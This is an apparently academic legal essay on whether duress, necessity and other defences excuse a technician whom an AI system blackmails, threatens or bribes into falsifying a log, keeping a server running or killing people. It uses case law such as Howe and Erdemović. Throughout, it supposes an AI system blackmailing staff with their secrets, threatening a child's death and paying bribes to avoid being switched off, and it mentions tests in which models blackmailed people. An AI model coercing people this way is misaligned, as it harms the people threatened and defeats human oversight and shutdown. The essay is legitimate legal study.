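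The Commission decided against this, partly because unlike harms are hard to compare. For example, a jury might have to weigh a severe injury against the disclosure of information that could endanger national security. Case B has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the technician does not know what the server is doing. The Commission also thought the test would shift attention from the person to the act, making duress more like a justification.

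Other places have been more flexible, as the Commission's survey shows:

- In a case about a regulatory offence, the Supreme Court of Kentucky held that jurors should hear about a defence based on a "just fear of great injury to person, reputation or property".
- South African law accepts threats to property, though not threats of mere financial loss, and requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm done.
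- In 1980, the Law Reform Commission of Victoria proposed admitting threats to property, livelihood and reputation, except in cases of murder and serious offences of injury. The defendant would have to show that nobody could fairly expect them to bear the risk.
- Australia's federal Criminal Code refers only to "threats", without saying how serious they must be.

The Australian federal rule is the most useful comparison for case B. It requires that the defendant reasonably believed there was no reasonable way to make the threat ineffective, and that committing the offence was a reasonable response. A blackmailed technician could at least argue both points to a jury. But if a manager was on call and could have disconnected the AI system, the technician would probably fail on the first. Extending duress to threats short of violence would therefore help the technician in case B less than one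 might expect.

A human blackmailer usually knows a few people's secrets, and loses leverage over anyone whose secret they reveal. An AI system that can read a company's email might learn the secrets of hundreds of people. It could expose one employee to convince the others that it was serious, and still have leverage over them.

This makes the present rule harsher, because many people could face the same choice at once and none would have a defence. It also makes a general excuse more dangerous, because one system could pressure a whole department into helping it and every member would go free. The first employee to report the threat may protect everybody else, because the company can then cut off the system's access. On balance, the possibility of many victims is a reason to keep the present rule for serious crimes and to treat people who report quickly much more gently.

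### Why the law takes the same threat seriously elsewhere

A person can be convicted of blackmail for a threat that would not excuse what the victim did in response. In *R v Tomlinson* (1895), as summarised by e-lawresources, a man demanded money and threatened to tell the victim's wife and friends about the victim's sexual encounters with another woman. The defendant argued that "menaces", the word in the statute, meant threats of violence or damage to property, but the court upheld his conviction. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), Lord Wright said that menaces included a threat of any action detrimental or unpleasant to the person concerned.

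Contract law is also more generous than criminal law to people who have been threatened. A person can ask a court to undo an agreement made under duress, and threats to property or economic interests may count as duress. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 in essence*, a summary of a textbook chapter, says that courts currently treat a threat to break a contract as illegitimate. A claim based on such a threat can still fail if the threat did not cause the agreement or the claimant had a practicable alternative.

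Blackmail is awkward for contract law because telling the truth about someone is often lawful. Lord Atkin pointed out in *Thorne* that the ordinary blackmailer threatens to do something he has a perfect right to do. Courts therefore consider the demand as well as the threat. A threat of lawful action is normally legitimate, but it can become illegitimate when someone uses it to back an improper demand.

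Suppose the AI system had used the affair to make the technician sign away $5,000 in overtime pay. The technician would have a good argument for undoing the agreement, although a court might not treat the system's threat as the company's own. Using the affair to get a false log entry is no less coercive, but it does not give the technician a criminal defence.

The difference makes sense. Undoing the agreement would take the money back from the company that gained from the threat, but excusing the false entry would leave the loss with whoever the crime had hurt, which in case B could be the company's customers. Contract law therefore shows that blackmail can coerce people, but not that it should excuse their crimes.

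### Control that builds up over months

A single blackmail message differs from a long campaign to control someone. Galoob and Sheley (2022), in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, discuss coercive control, in which an abuser regulates another person's daily life through violence, humiliation, isolation or control of money. They describe a woman known as G.M., whose husband beat her, tracked her movements and sent her out to sell sex and buy crack cocaine. Police in New York arrested her six times in 1997 and 1998.

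G.M. would have struggled to plead duress because it was unclear whether a specific threat led to each crime. Her husband's threats about her children might also have failed the immediacy test, since the children were in the Dominican Republic. New York later created a defence for trafficking victims, but it would have covered only her two prostitution charges, not those for drug possession or trespass.

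According to Galoob and Sheley, most legal scholars think of coercion as wrongful pressure, in which someone makes a wrongful threat and the target feels pressed to obey. Galoob and Sheley prefer an "enforcement approach", which defines coercion as using power to determine what another person will or will not do. They propose an additional defence, broader than duress, for people who live under coercive control.

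An AI system could have that sort of power over a worker without threatening violence. If it set the worker's shifts, read their messages, controlled the doors and decided when they were paid, it could punish small acts of disobedience for months. The proposed defence would suit that worker fairly well, but it would be of little help to the technician in case B, who received one message on one night and was otherwise free. The technician was certainly coerced on the ordinary view of coercion, so the obstacle is the legal limit on which threats count, not the theory of coercion.

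### Protection for victims of slavery and trafficking

The defendants in *Dao* also relied on Article 26 of the European convention on trafficking, which requires states to allow for the possibility of not punishing victims for crimes they were compelled to commit. The Court of Appeal held that Article 26 did not widen the defence of duress. Prosecutors remained free to drop a case, judges to stop an abusive prosecution, and courts to reduce the sentence.

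Parliament went further in section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which gives an adult a defence if they committed the offence because they were compelled to, the compulsion was attributable to slavery or to exploitation connected with trafficking, and a reasonable person in the same situation would have had no realistic alternative. The reasonable person is assumed to share the defendant's age, sex, and any physical or mental illness or disability. The defence does not require a threat of death or serious injury, so blackmail could be part of the compulsion. The defence is easier for children to establish because they do not have to prove compulsion.

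Schedule 4 of the Act excludes many offences from the defence, including murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, robbery and perverting the course of justice. Fraud and false accounting are not listed, so the exclusions would not prevent a trafficked technician from using the defence for a false record that amounted to either offence.

The law is less clear if an AI system is the exploiter. Under section 45, a person can be compelled by another person or by their circumstances, so the immediate pressure need not come from a human. But the compulsion must be connected to slavery or trafficking, and the Act defines both as offences committed by "a person". In English statutes that word normally includes companies, but an AI system is not a company.

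If a gang used an AI system to control its workers, the defence could apply because the gang would be the exploiter. It could also apply if people had trafficked a worker and an AI system later took advantage of the situation this left the worker in. If no human or company was responsible for the exploitation at any stage, a court following the wording would probably refuse the defence. That would be a poor result because the worker would be no freer than if a person had been in charge.

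Section 45 clearly does not cover Case B, whoever is behind the threat. Nobody trafficked the technician, and demanding one false log entry from an employee who can go home in the morning is not slavery.

### What is left for the blackmailed helper

English courts would normally also require a danger of death or serious injury for a defence of necessity, even if the offence was trivial. Sir James Stephen's definition of necessity, quoted by the Crown Prosecution Service, is worded more broadly. It covers an act done only to avoid "inevitable and irreparable evil", provided that the act did no more than was necessary and was not out of proportion. A ruined marriage might be an irreparable evil in that sense.

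The Model Penal Code is more permissive, because section 3.02 does not limit the kinds of harm a person may act to prevent. A blackmailed person who parked illegally for five minutes to stop a colleague from being publicly disgraced would have a respectable argument. The technician's argument is weaker, because a court might doubt that a spouse learning the truth is a harm the law should help prevent, and because the technician could have reported the threat.

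The decision whether to prosecute will often matter more than any defence. English prosecutors must ask whether a prosecution is in the public interest as well as whether they can prove the case, and it counts against prosecuting if the suspect was coerced. They could consider what the AI system threatened, how serious the crime was, and how soon the helper reported it. But prosecutors have discretion, so the technician could not rely on avoiding prosecution when deciding what to do.

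A court that convicts someone who was blackmailed into a crime can reduce the sentence because of the blackmail. In *A, R. v* (2010), a Court of Appeal case, a woman had told police her husband had raped her, then withdrew the complaint and falsely said she had made it up. She said that her husband had pressed her to retract, and that his sister had told her to expect only a suspended sentence. A judge sent her to prison for eight months for perverting the course of justice.

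The appeal judges replaced this with a community sentence and two years' supervision. They said courts should recognise the pressures on someone in such a relationship, which can be direct or "immensely subtle", and should show compassion. She later appealed against the conviction itself and lost. According to the Law Gazette's *Appeal*, the court found no basis for concluding that she had felt exposed to violence or the threat of it when she made the false retractions.

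The two decisions show that the same pressure can fail as a defence and still keep someone out of prison. They are of limited help to the technician, because the judges called the case exceptional and it involved a woman who had suffered serious abuse. More generally, English sentencing guidelines treat involvement through coercion, intimidation or exploitation as a reason for a lighter sentence.

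Section 5K2.12 of the US Sentencing Guidelines formerly allowed federal courts to give a lower sentence to someone who had committed a crime because of "serious coercion, blackmail or duress" that fell short of a complete defence. But the coercion ordinarily had to involve a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar, so a threat to expose an affair might not have qualified.

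The US Sentencing Commission removed section 5K2.12 in November 2025, along with most other provisions for departing from the recommended range. Federal judges must still consider the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's history, and they can go below the range for those reasons. A blackmailed defendant can therefore still make the same argument, without having to fit it into section 5K2.12, but can no longer cite a guideline that mentions blackmail.

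### Case B from charge to sentence

Suppose the AI system's message arrives at 23:00 with a deadline of 02:00 and a screenshot that proves the affair. A manager is on call and could disconnect the system within minutes, but the technician tells nobody, leaves the server on and records it as off. The server is running billing jobs, and leaving it on harms nobody. The company finds the false entry a week later.

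In England, the prosecutor would first have to find an offence, because there is no general crime of writing something untrue in an employer's log. False accounting covers only records made or required for an accounting purpose, which a maintenance log may not be. Fraud requires an intention to gain or cause loss in money or other property, and the technician wanted to save a marriage. The case could easily end with the company dismissing the technician and no court considering the blackmail.

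New Jersey has a more suitable offence in its law on falsifying records, with a maximum sentence of 18 months.

Duress fails, even if the technician proves that the threat was genuine and that most married people would have given in. Necessity also looks weak, because calling the manager would have dealt with the danger to the server. The call might not have saved the marriage, since the system could have sent the screenshot before anyone disconnected it, but a court is unlikely to accept that trying to save the marriage justified deceiving the employer.

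The blackmail should still affect the outcome considerably. A first offender in New Jersey may be able to have the charge dismissed by completing a pretrial programme. If the case goes to court, the judge can consider substantial grounds that tend to excuse the conduct but don't amount to a defence. Prison is very unlikely on these facts, partly because there is a presumption against imprisoning a first offender for a crime at this level.

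The technician could improve their legal position by correcting the log and reporting the message the next morning. Doing so would support the claim that they acted out of fear, and would let the company look for other victims. If the technician had known that the server was destroying hospital records, the sentence could be much heavier, because they would have put a secret ahead of the patients' interests.

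Once the technician gives in, the AI system can also threaten to reveal the false entry, much as the system in case D threatens to reveal the photography job. If the technician has a month to report both threats but obeys again and makes a second false entry, a judge will have much less reason to be lenient about that entry.

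## Killing and mass harm under threat

A false log entry is a fairly small crime for a court to excuse. Suppose instead that the AI system in case A demands an act that will kill people, and threatens to have the technician's daughter killed. The technician has good reason to believe the threat and no safe way out, so the plea passes the ordinary tests for duress.

The data centre has rooms that fill with carbon dioxide to put out a fire, and it hosts the controls of a dam. The AI system could make any of these demands:

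- The engineer. The technician must release the gas into a locked room where an engineer is working. If the technician refuses, the engineer lives and the daughter dies.
- The doomed engineer. The AI system will release the gas itself in one minute, but orders the technician to press the button first. If the technician refuses, the engineer and the daughter both die.
- The dam. The technician must open the floodgates at night, which will drown about a thousand people in the town below.

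### The English bar

In England, duress is no defence to murder. The House of Lords settled this in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), which denied the defence both to killers and to people who help them. According to the case summary *R v Howe & Bannister*, Howe and Bannister, aged 19 and 20, beat a 17-year-old on the orders of a 35-year-old man called Murray, and another man then strangled the victim. Howe and Bannister faced similar treatment if they disobeyed. The next night they strangled a second victim themselves, again on Murray's orders.

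Two judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later collected the reasons for the rule in a joint opinion, ICTY (1997). Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that a man "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent". In *Howe*, Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should let anyone choose that one innocent person should die rather than another.

Hale's sentence does not quite fit the technician, who might be willing to die but is being asked to let a daughter die. Lord Griffiths stated the rule more broadly in *Howe*, saying that nobody may take an innocent life, even to save "his own or another's life".

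*R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) strongly influenced the rule. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed a weak cabin boy and eaten him to stay alive. The jury found that the boy would probably have died before them, but the judges rejected necessity as a defence to murder. The Crown then commuted the death sentences to six months in prison.

The House of Lords extended the bar on the duress defence to attempted murder in *R v Gotts* (1992). A father had threatened to shoot his 16-year-old son unless the boy killed his mother. The boy stabbed her, but she survived. The majority thought it would be anomalous to allow the defence for attempted murder, which requires an intention to kill, while denying it for murder, which a person can commit while intending only serious injury. Lord Keith dissented, saying that the defence had so many anomalies that Parliament should deal with it (speech reprinted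 by Pakistan Case Law).

A handout from Garden Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, quotes the Court of Appeal's statement in *Abdul-Hussain* that neither duress by threats nor duress of circumstances is a defence to murder, attempted murder and some forms of treason. For these offences, it therefore makes no difference whether an AI system counts as a person who can make a threat.

The technician's knowledge does matter, because murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure. A jury may infer that intention if the technician knew that death was virtually certain. A technician who opened the floodgates believing that the valley was empty would not be guilty of murder. If the prosecution charged manslaughter instead, the technician could plead duress, even though a thousand people had died. The English bar on duress depends on the charge, so a person who killed many people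 can have a defence that is denied to someone who killed one.

A court that convicts the technician of murder must impose a life sentence. The judge can consider the threat only when setting the minimum term the technician must serve in prison.

### Leaving the question to a jury

The Model Penal Code allows duress as a defense to murder. Jurors would decide whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted the threat, and they would find it hard to ignore how many people the technician had killed. The Code's commentary, which the ICTY opinion quotes, calls it "hypocritical" to impose a standard that judges would not claim they could meet themselves.

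According to the two judges, only a small minority of American states had adopted the section without reservation. New Jersey, which otherwise follows the Code closely, allows duress in a murder case only to reduce the crime to manslaughter.

The Code's defence of necessity leads to different results because it depends on a comparison of the harms. The drafters suggested that killing may be justified if it saves more lives than it takes. If the AI system threatened to drown the town unless the technician killed the engineer, the technician would have a serious defence of necessity. If only one life were at stake on each side, necessity would fail and the technician would have to rely on duress.

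In *R v Aravena*, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that people charged as parties to a murder can rely on duress as a common law defence. Canadian Lawyer quotes the judges' example of a choice very like the technician's, in which a woman must choose between an innocent third party's life and her own child's. The judges described the two harms as "of comparable gravity". The ruling would help a technician who had unlocked a door for a killer more than one who pressed the button, but the reasoning about the child applies equally to both.

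In *State v Goliath*, the South African appeal judge Rumpff said that ordinary people value their own lives above those of others, and that only heroes deliberately do otherwise. Refusing the defence of duress in every murder case would therefore hold people who kill under threat to a higher standard than the average person can meet.

### Dražen Erdemović

The best-known case about mass killing under threat is that of Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old private in the Bosnian Serb army. According to the appeal judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), his commanders sent him and seven other men to a farm near Pilica on 16 July 1995, days after the army took the town of Srebrenica. When they arrived, they learned that they were to shoot Muslim men and boys who would be brought from the town by bus.

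The buses began arriving at about ten in the morning. Guards took the prisoners to a field in groups of ten and lined them up with their backs to the squad. The shooting lasted until about three in the afternoon and killed roughly 1,200 people. Erdemović thought he had killed about 70 himself.

Erdemović had refused at first. He testified that he was told to "line up with them and we will kill you too". He had a wife and a nine-month-old son, and he had already seen his unit's commander order a man's death for disobedience. During the day he tried to save one prisoner, but the man in charge said he wanted no witnesses. Later, Erdemović refused to help kill about 500 more men in a public building in Pilica. Three of his comrades supported him, and he did not have to take part.

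Erdemović confessed before any investigator knew of his role and pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. The first trial judges sentenced him to ten years. They gave him no credit for duress, because only his own testimony supported it.

According to the ICTY's press summary, *Erdemovic Case* (1997), the appeal judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, who wrote the joint opinion, found that national laws conflicted too much to supply a rule. They agreed that a threat reduces blame, but thought courts should reflect this by giving a lighter sentence. They wanted soldiers to know that a threat would not get them acquitted, because the law of war exists largely to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

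Erdemović could argue that his refusal would have saved nobody, since the rest of the squad would have shot the same men. National courts had disagreed about such cases:

- An Italian court acquitted a man called Masetti, who had organised an execution on his commander's orders, because the prisoners would have died without him.
- A German court in 1954 acquitted 18 of 19 policemen who had shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto, finding that they had acted under duress.
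- A Norwegian court refused the defence to three policemen who had helped execute a man already condemned by a Nazi court, although it accepted that refusing would have cost them their lives.

McDonald and Vohrah rejected the Italian approach with an example close to the technician's case. The approach would acquit a soldier whose victims would have died anyway, but convict a parent who shot innocent people to save a child. They thought it equally unrealistic to expect either of them to refuse, so they saw no good reason for the distinction and would deny the defence to both.

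The presiding judge, Cassese (1997), replied in his *Separate and Dissenting Opinion* that the tribunal should not make policy. Since no special rule on killing existed, he argued, the general rule on duress should apply, including its requirement that the crime be no worse than the threatened harm. He accepted that a person who kills to save their own life may never meet that requirement, but thought it could be met if the victims would certainly die anyway, because refusing would only add another death.

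Cassese gave the example of a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to their execution. The killers order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed himself, so that he will share their guilt and keep quiet. Cassese thought the law should not require the driver to die rather than kill, and that a light sentence would not be enough, because any conviction would still imply that he should have chosen death. Cassese would have held a trial to establish whether Erdemović's victims would have been killed anyway and whether Erdemović had joined his unit knowing what it did.

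Cassese's argument is stronger than some of the precedents he cites. He seriously doubted the facts that the German courts had accepted, and many of the defendants in those cases had a strong motive to exaggerate the threat.

Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and prosecutors accepted that he had acted under threat of death. In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1998), new trial judges found that he had faced a choice to "kill or be killed". Both sides had recommended seven years, but the judges gave him five, partly because he had confessed and helped investigators. He went to Norway to serve the rest of his sentence, and ICTY's *Fiche informative «Ferme de Pilica»* records his early release on 13 August 1999. Including custody before trial, he had spent less than three and a half years in detention.

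The appeal ruling is weaker authority against the technician than it first appears. The judges limited it to soldiers, who they said should expect the risk of death, at least when the life in danger is their own. The technician is a civilian trying to save a daughter. But the judges also spoke of an absolute moral rule against killing the innocent, which would cover anyone.

### The greater-harm rule in the Rome Statute

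The Rome Statute allows duress as a defence even to killing, as long as the defendant does not intend to cause more harm than was threatened. In the engineer case, the technician intends one death to prevent another, so the harms are equal and the defence is available. It is also available in the case of the doomed engineer. In the dam case, it fails if the technician knows that the town is full of people.

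The rule refers to what the person intends, so someone who makes an honest mistake could still have the defence. A technician who believed that the town had been evacuated would not intend a thousand deaths. But the technician must also have acted reasonably, and relying on the AI system's claim that nobody was there would probably not be reasonable.

In *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality*, Chiesa (2008) criticises both this rule and Cassese's opinion for requiring the defendant to have chosen the lesser evil, which is a test for a justification. A person who pleads an excuse admits doing wrong, so it is odd to demand proof that the act was for the best. The Statute has not ended the argument, and Lubaale (2025) describes the International Criminal Court's rulings on duress as inconsistent.

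### What the theories of duress imply

Westen and Mangiafico (2003) treat duress as a justification, which applies when giving in averts the greater harm. Dressler (1989) treats it as an excuse for people who had no fair chance to do otherwise. For Rosen (2014), the excuse depends on whether giving in shows a lack of proper concern for other people. The results in the table are inferences from these three ideas, since none of them wrote about this technician.

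| Theory | The engineer | The doomed engineer | The dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averting the greater harm | No defence, because the harms are equal | Justified, because one person dies instead of two | No defence |
| No fair chance to do otherwise | Probably an excuse | An excuse | No excuse, if what is fair depends on the harm done |
| No lack of proper concern | Probably an excuse | An excuse, unless the technician was careless about the facts | No excuse |

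The engineer's case is the hardest for a theory of justification. If only the number of deaths counts, the technician who kills the engineer to save a daughter has no more defence than someone who kills for money. The daughter's life might count for more because she is the technician's child, but the engineer's parents could give the same reason for counting the engineer's life for more. It is more natural to say that the killing was wrong but the technician may still deserve an excuse.

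Dressler's idea explains why. Most people would not think that a parent with a minute to choose between a child and a stranger had a fair chance to obey the law. Rosen's idea leads to the same result. A parent can put their own child first and still care about the engineer, and the technician might have tried to warn him before giving in with horror. If the technician had pressed the button without a thought for the engineer, the excuse based on Rosen's idea would be much weaker.

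All three theories favour the technician who kills the engineer, but only if the engineer would have died anyway. The technician has only the AI system's word for this, and the system has an obvious reason to lie. If it can release the gas itself, it is unclear why it needs anyone to press the button. It may want the technician to have killed someone because that makes later blackmail easier, as in Cassese's example of the van driver. Or it may be unable to release the gas, in which case refusing would save the engineer.

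The dam case shows a weakness in any theory based only on pressure. The technician faces the same loss as before, so if the fear of losing a daughter removes a fair chance to refuse, it does so however many people will drown. Dressler's idea would therefore excuse a thousand deaths unless what is fair to expect also depends on the harm done. Chiesa accepts something like this, arguing that the case for an excuse weakens as the crime grows more serious. He would still have excused Erdemović, because refusing would not have saved the victims.

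Rosen's idea handles the dam case more easily. Someone who lets a thousand strangers die to save one person, even a daughter, gives the strangers too little weight. But the idea doesn't specify how many people must die before love for a child becomes disregard for everyone else. With two or three victims, I expect thoughtful jurors to disagree.

A single theory may not cover all these cases. *Killing Under Duress* (1989) argues that some killings under threat are justified and others merely excusable, and that the Lords in *Howe* took too simple a view of duress. This distinction fits the technician's case better than an absolute rule does. Killing the doomed engineer may be justified, killing the engineer who would have lived may be excusable, and opening the dam should be neither.

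### Would an absolute bar deter anyone?

Supporters of the bar argue that threats are only worth making if they work. If people know they will go to prison for killing under threat, more of them may refuse, and gangs and commanders will gain less by threatening them. McDonald and Vohrah thought this especially important in war, when superiors often use threats to make reluctant soldiers commit atrocities.

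The people the bar is meant to influence are the least likely to respond to it. Hobbes's point about people facing immediate death, quoted in *Understanding Criminal Law*, applies equally to a parent who expects a child to die within minutes.

The ordinary tests for duress already encourage people to look for a way out and to stay away from violent groups, since a person who ignored a safe escape or joined a gang can lose the defence to any crime. Any further deterrence from the bar would apply only to people who had no escape and were not at fault, and they are the hardest to deter.

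Lighter sentences weaken the deterrent further. The two judges said that a person who kills under duress may sometimes receive no punishment, which is humane but gives a frightened soldier little reason to refuse to kill. England's life sentence is more frightening, but people whom no sentence could have influenced receive the same sentence. *Duress as a Defence in a Case of Murder* (2017) argues that the tribunal could not pursue deterrence without violating a fundamental legal principle.

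Erdemović's second refusal, however, is some evidence that a clear rule might help soldiers to refuse together, because he avoided the killings in the public building when three comrades supported him. A technician working alone on a night shift would not have that support.

The argument that barring the duress defence makes threats less useful is weaker when the threatener is an AI system. Sir James Stephen, who worried about collusion, assumed a criminal who wants his agents free to work again. An AI system that needs one button pressed loses nothing if the technician goes to prison. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models blackmailed people in tests because the situation resembled a familiar kind of story. If so, a change in the law of duress is unlikely to affect that behaviour.

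An AI system that planned carefully might make fewer threats if it expected people to refuse. But it can write to 200 employees almost as easily as to one, and may need only one of them to give in. To deter it, the bar on using duress as a defence would have to make nearly everyone refuse.

The claim that a threatened person cannot be deterred is also weaker here, because a message from maintenance software may be a bluff and is easier to doubt than a gunman in the room. A technician who is unsure has more reason to consider the risk of prison, and may call the police or check on the daughter first. The bar therefore has some value in doubtful cases, although the ordinary requirement of a reasonable belief in the threat has much of the same effect.

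For something as dangerous as a dam, the operator can do more than the criminal law to prevent harm. It can require two people at different sites to approve opening the floodgates, so that the AI system would have to coerce both of them, and either could raise the alarm.

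## Payment and inducement

In case C, the AI system offers the technician $20,000 to leave the server running and record it as off. It makes no threat, and the technician accepts. Most people would blame this technician more than the one in case A, and this technician is also more culpable under the law. But an offer can look much like a threat if the technician badly needs the money, especially if the AI system caused that need.

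### Telling a threat from an offer

A message's wording does not show whether it is a threat. "Leave the server on and your daughter will be safe" sounds like a promise, while "switch it off and you lose $20,000" sounds like a threat. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test that most later writers have used or argued with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat would leave the person worse off than a baseline, which Nozick called the "normal or natural or expected course of events", while an offer would not.

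The test compares the outcome the technician likes less with an ordinary night, when no message arrives. In case A, that outcome is an attack on the daughter, which is far worse than an ordinary night, so case A is a threat. In case C, it is going home without the $20,000, as on any ordinary night, so case C is an offer.

The test is harder to apply when what usually happens is unjust. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick thought that in such cases we should use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is making a threat.

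In a 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline, by which a proposal is a threat if it would make the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. On his account, it coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. In *Coercion*, Kiener writes that a threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle them to kill, but a threat to cut off their arm may entitle them to damage a car.

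Case D is awkward for a purely moral baseline. The AI system threatens to report the photography job, and a company's software arguably ought to report it. If so, reporting it would leave the technician no worse off than they should be, yet the message is plainly a threat. Stevens's *Coercive Offers* (1988) makes the same objection with a blackmailer who threatens to tell the police about a real crime. According to Kiener, some theorists deal with such cases much as contract law does, by looking at the demand as well as the threatened act.

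A message can also mix the two, by promising $20,000 if the server stays on and an attack on the daughter if it goes off. Hillel Steiner called such a proposal a "throffer". His test ranks three situations by how much the person wants them. Let *a* be complying, *b* refusing, and *n* what would have happened without any proposal:

- In an offer, *a* > *b* = *n*.
- In a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*.
- In a throffer, *a* > *n* > *b*.

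Stevens points out that these rankings can lead to the wrong answer. An honest technician might hate falsifying a log even for $20,000. The mixed message would then leave them worse off whatever they did, so it would count as a pure threat under Steiner's test, even though it still includes an offer of money. Stevens instead compares each act with the same act without any proposal, as in this table.

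| Message | Effect on leaving the server on | Effect on switching it off | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: injury if the server goes off | None | Much worse | Threat |
| Case C: $20,000 if the server stays on | Better | None | Offer |
| Both together | Better | Much worse | Throffer |

For a plea of duress, only the violent half of a throffer counts.

### Whether an offer can coerce

Most writers since Nozick have held that only threats coerce. David Zimmerman disagreed in 1981, arguing that an offer can coerce if the party making it is keeping the other person from something better. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island. The offer is coercive if the employer is stopping anyone from building a boat, but exploitative and not coercive if the employer merely found the person there.

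*Coercive Wage Offers* describes an objection by Lawrence Alexander. Employers could always give their capital to their workers, who would prefer that. If not doing so counts as "preventing" a better situation, almost every job offer is coercive, and calling an offer coercive no longer distinguishes bad offers from ordinary ones.

Joel Feinberg's theory is broader than Zimmerman's. He imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg thought this offer coercive because refusing it would be unbearable, even though the millionaire did not cause the illness. One difficulty is that his theory depends mainly on how much pressure a person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it could therefore count an extremely tempting offer as coercive, or a threat to pat someone on the back if that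 person dreaded it enough.

In case C as it stands, the offer is not coercive under any of these theories. The technician has a job and no urgent debts, and the AI system is not keeping them from anything. They can refuse and be no worse off than before the offer.

In a variant of the case, the technician owes $20,000 to a lender who will take their home on Friday. The AI system did not cause the debt but has read about it in the technician's email. Stevens discusses a similar case from Nozick. The police have arrested a drug addict's usual supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest promises the addict drugs for beating someone up. Stevens classes this as an offer, because the addict would have had no drugs that day anyway.

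Zimmerman would say that the AI system exploits the indebted technician without coercing them. Wertheimer's theory probably leads to the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a passer-by who demands an enormous sum to rescue a drowning person, though the rescue would be easy. If the drowning person has no right to be saved, the demand is neither a threat nor coercion on Wertheimer's view, and the technician has even less of a right to $20,000. Only Feinberg's theory helps the technician much, and even then they would have to show that neither bankruptcy nor a deal with the lender would have solved their debt problem.

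The result changes if the AI system caused the debt. Suppose it used its access to the payment account to stop the technician's wages three months ago, hid this, and now offers the $20,000. On Zimmerman's theory the offer is coercive, because the system is keeping the technician from a better position they would otherwise have had. On Wertheimer's theory it is close to a threat, because the system proposes to leave the technician without money the company owes them. In a comparable example from Stevens, someone who owes a million dollars will repay it only if the creditor does them a favour.

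Alexander's objection is weak here, because the wages already belonged to the technician. But this reply depends on a judgment about who had a right to the money, and Zimmerman wanted a theory that didn't rely on such moral judgments. The problem is clearer if the AI system merely gave overtime shifts to other people, because whether it "prevented" the technician from earning more would then depend on whether the technician had any claim to those shifts.

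The encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be largely verbal, since the ban on boats coerces the islander, not the wage. The same seems true of the technician. The AI system coerced the technician by stopping the wages, and the natural remedy is to get them paid.

### Why payment gives no defence

Neither English law nor the Model Penal Code has a general defence for people who break the law for money. The simplest reason is that they have an acceptable alternative, which is to say no, as the technician in case C could have done. The law can fairly expect people to turn down a profit when taking it means deceiving someone else.

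The indebted technician's alternative is worse, but poverty does not usually excuse crime either. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), homeless families had moved into empty council houses, and the English Court of Appeal rejected their plea of necessity. Lord Denning feared that if homelessness excused trespass, nobody's house would be safe. A technician who deceives an employer to save a home has a weaker case than families who moved into unused houses.

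Even if the lender were a violent loan shark, the technician would still face the problem that defeated the defendant in *R v Cole*, because the lender demanded money rather than a false log entry.

A technician whose wages the AI system stopped deserves more sympathy, but they could have taken the safer course of asking the company why it had not paid them. Even if the offer was coercive, the technician may be no less to blame. Kiener warns that pressure can amount to wrongful interference without being enough to reduce blame for a serious wrong.

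The difference between threats and offers matters less to criminal liability than these arguments imply. If the AI system had threatened to empty the technician's savings account of $20,000, the technician would still have no defence of duress, because nobody threatened violence. The difference matters more to blame, because a person who gives in to protect their savings is trying to keep what is theirs, while the technician in case C is trying to profit from deceiving the company.

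### What the money adds

A payment is good evidence that the technician knew the log entry was false. Someone who records a running server as off might have looked at the wrong machine, but this is hard to believe if they received $20,000 ten minutes later. The size of the payment also matters, because few people would think an honest log entry was worth that much.

In England, the payment could also show the intention to gain that was missing in case B. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation and intending to make a gain by it. In case C, the technician makes the false entry to get $20,000. The Act does not require the gain to come from the person deceived, so it should not matter that the company lost nothing when it read the log.

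English sentencing guidelines treat financial gain as a reason for a heavier sentence, even for offences not normally committed for profit. This applies to the technician even though the AI system never paid, because the motive was the same.

The effect is greatest in cases of murder. Suppose the AI system pays the technician to release the gas on the engineer. In England the technician would get a life sentence, as for any murder, but the normal starting point for the minimum term is 30 years for a murder done for payment, against 15 years for one with no special aggravating feature.

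In the United States, the federal murder-for-hire statute, 18 U.S.C. §1958, makes it a crime to use the mail, a phone or a similar facility of interstate commerce with the intent that someone commit a murder for money. The penalty is up to ten years in prison if nobody is hurt, and life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. The statute refers to "a promise or agreement to pay" but does not specify who must make it.

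A defence lawyer could argue that a technician who kills for an AI system's money has not committed murder for hire, because an AI system cannot make an agreement. But courts have often convicted customers who tried to hire a killer and were dealing with an undercover officer who never meant to carry out the bargain. If a murder-for-hire statute does not require both parties to be sincere, it is hard to see why the technician should fall outside it.

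### Bribery when the payer is not a person

Bribery normally involves two offenders, one who pays and one who takes. An AI system is not a legal person, so a system acting alone cannot commit the offence of paying. Whether the technician can still be guilty of taking the bribe depends on the wording of each statute.

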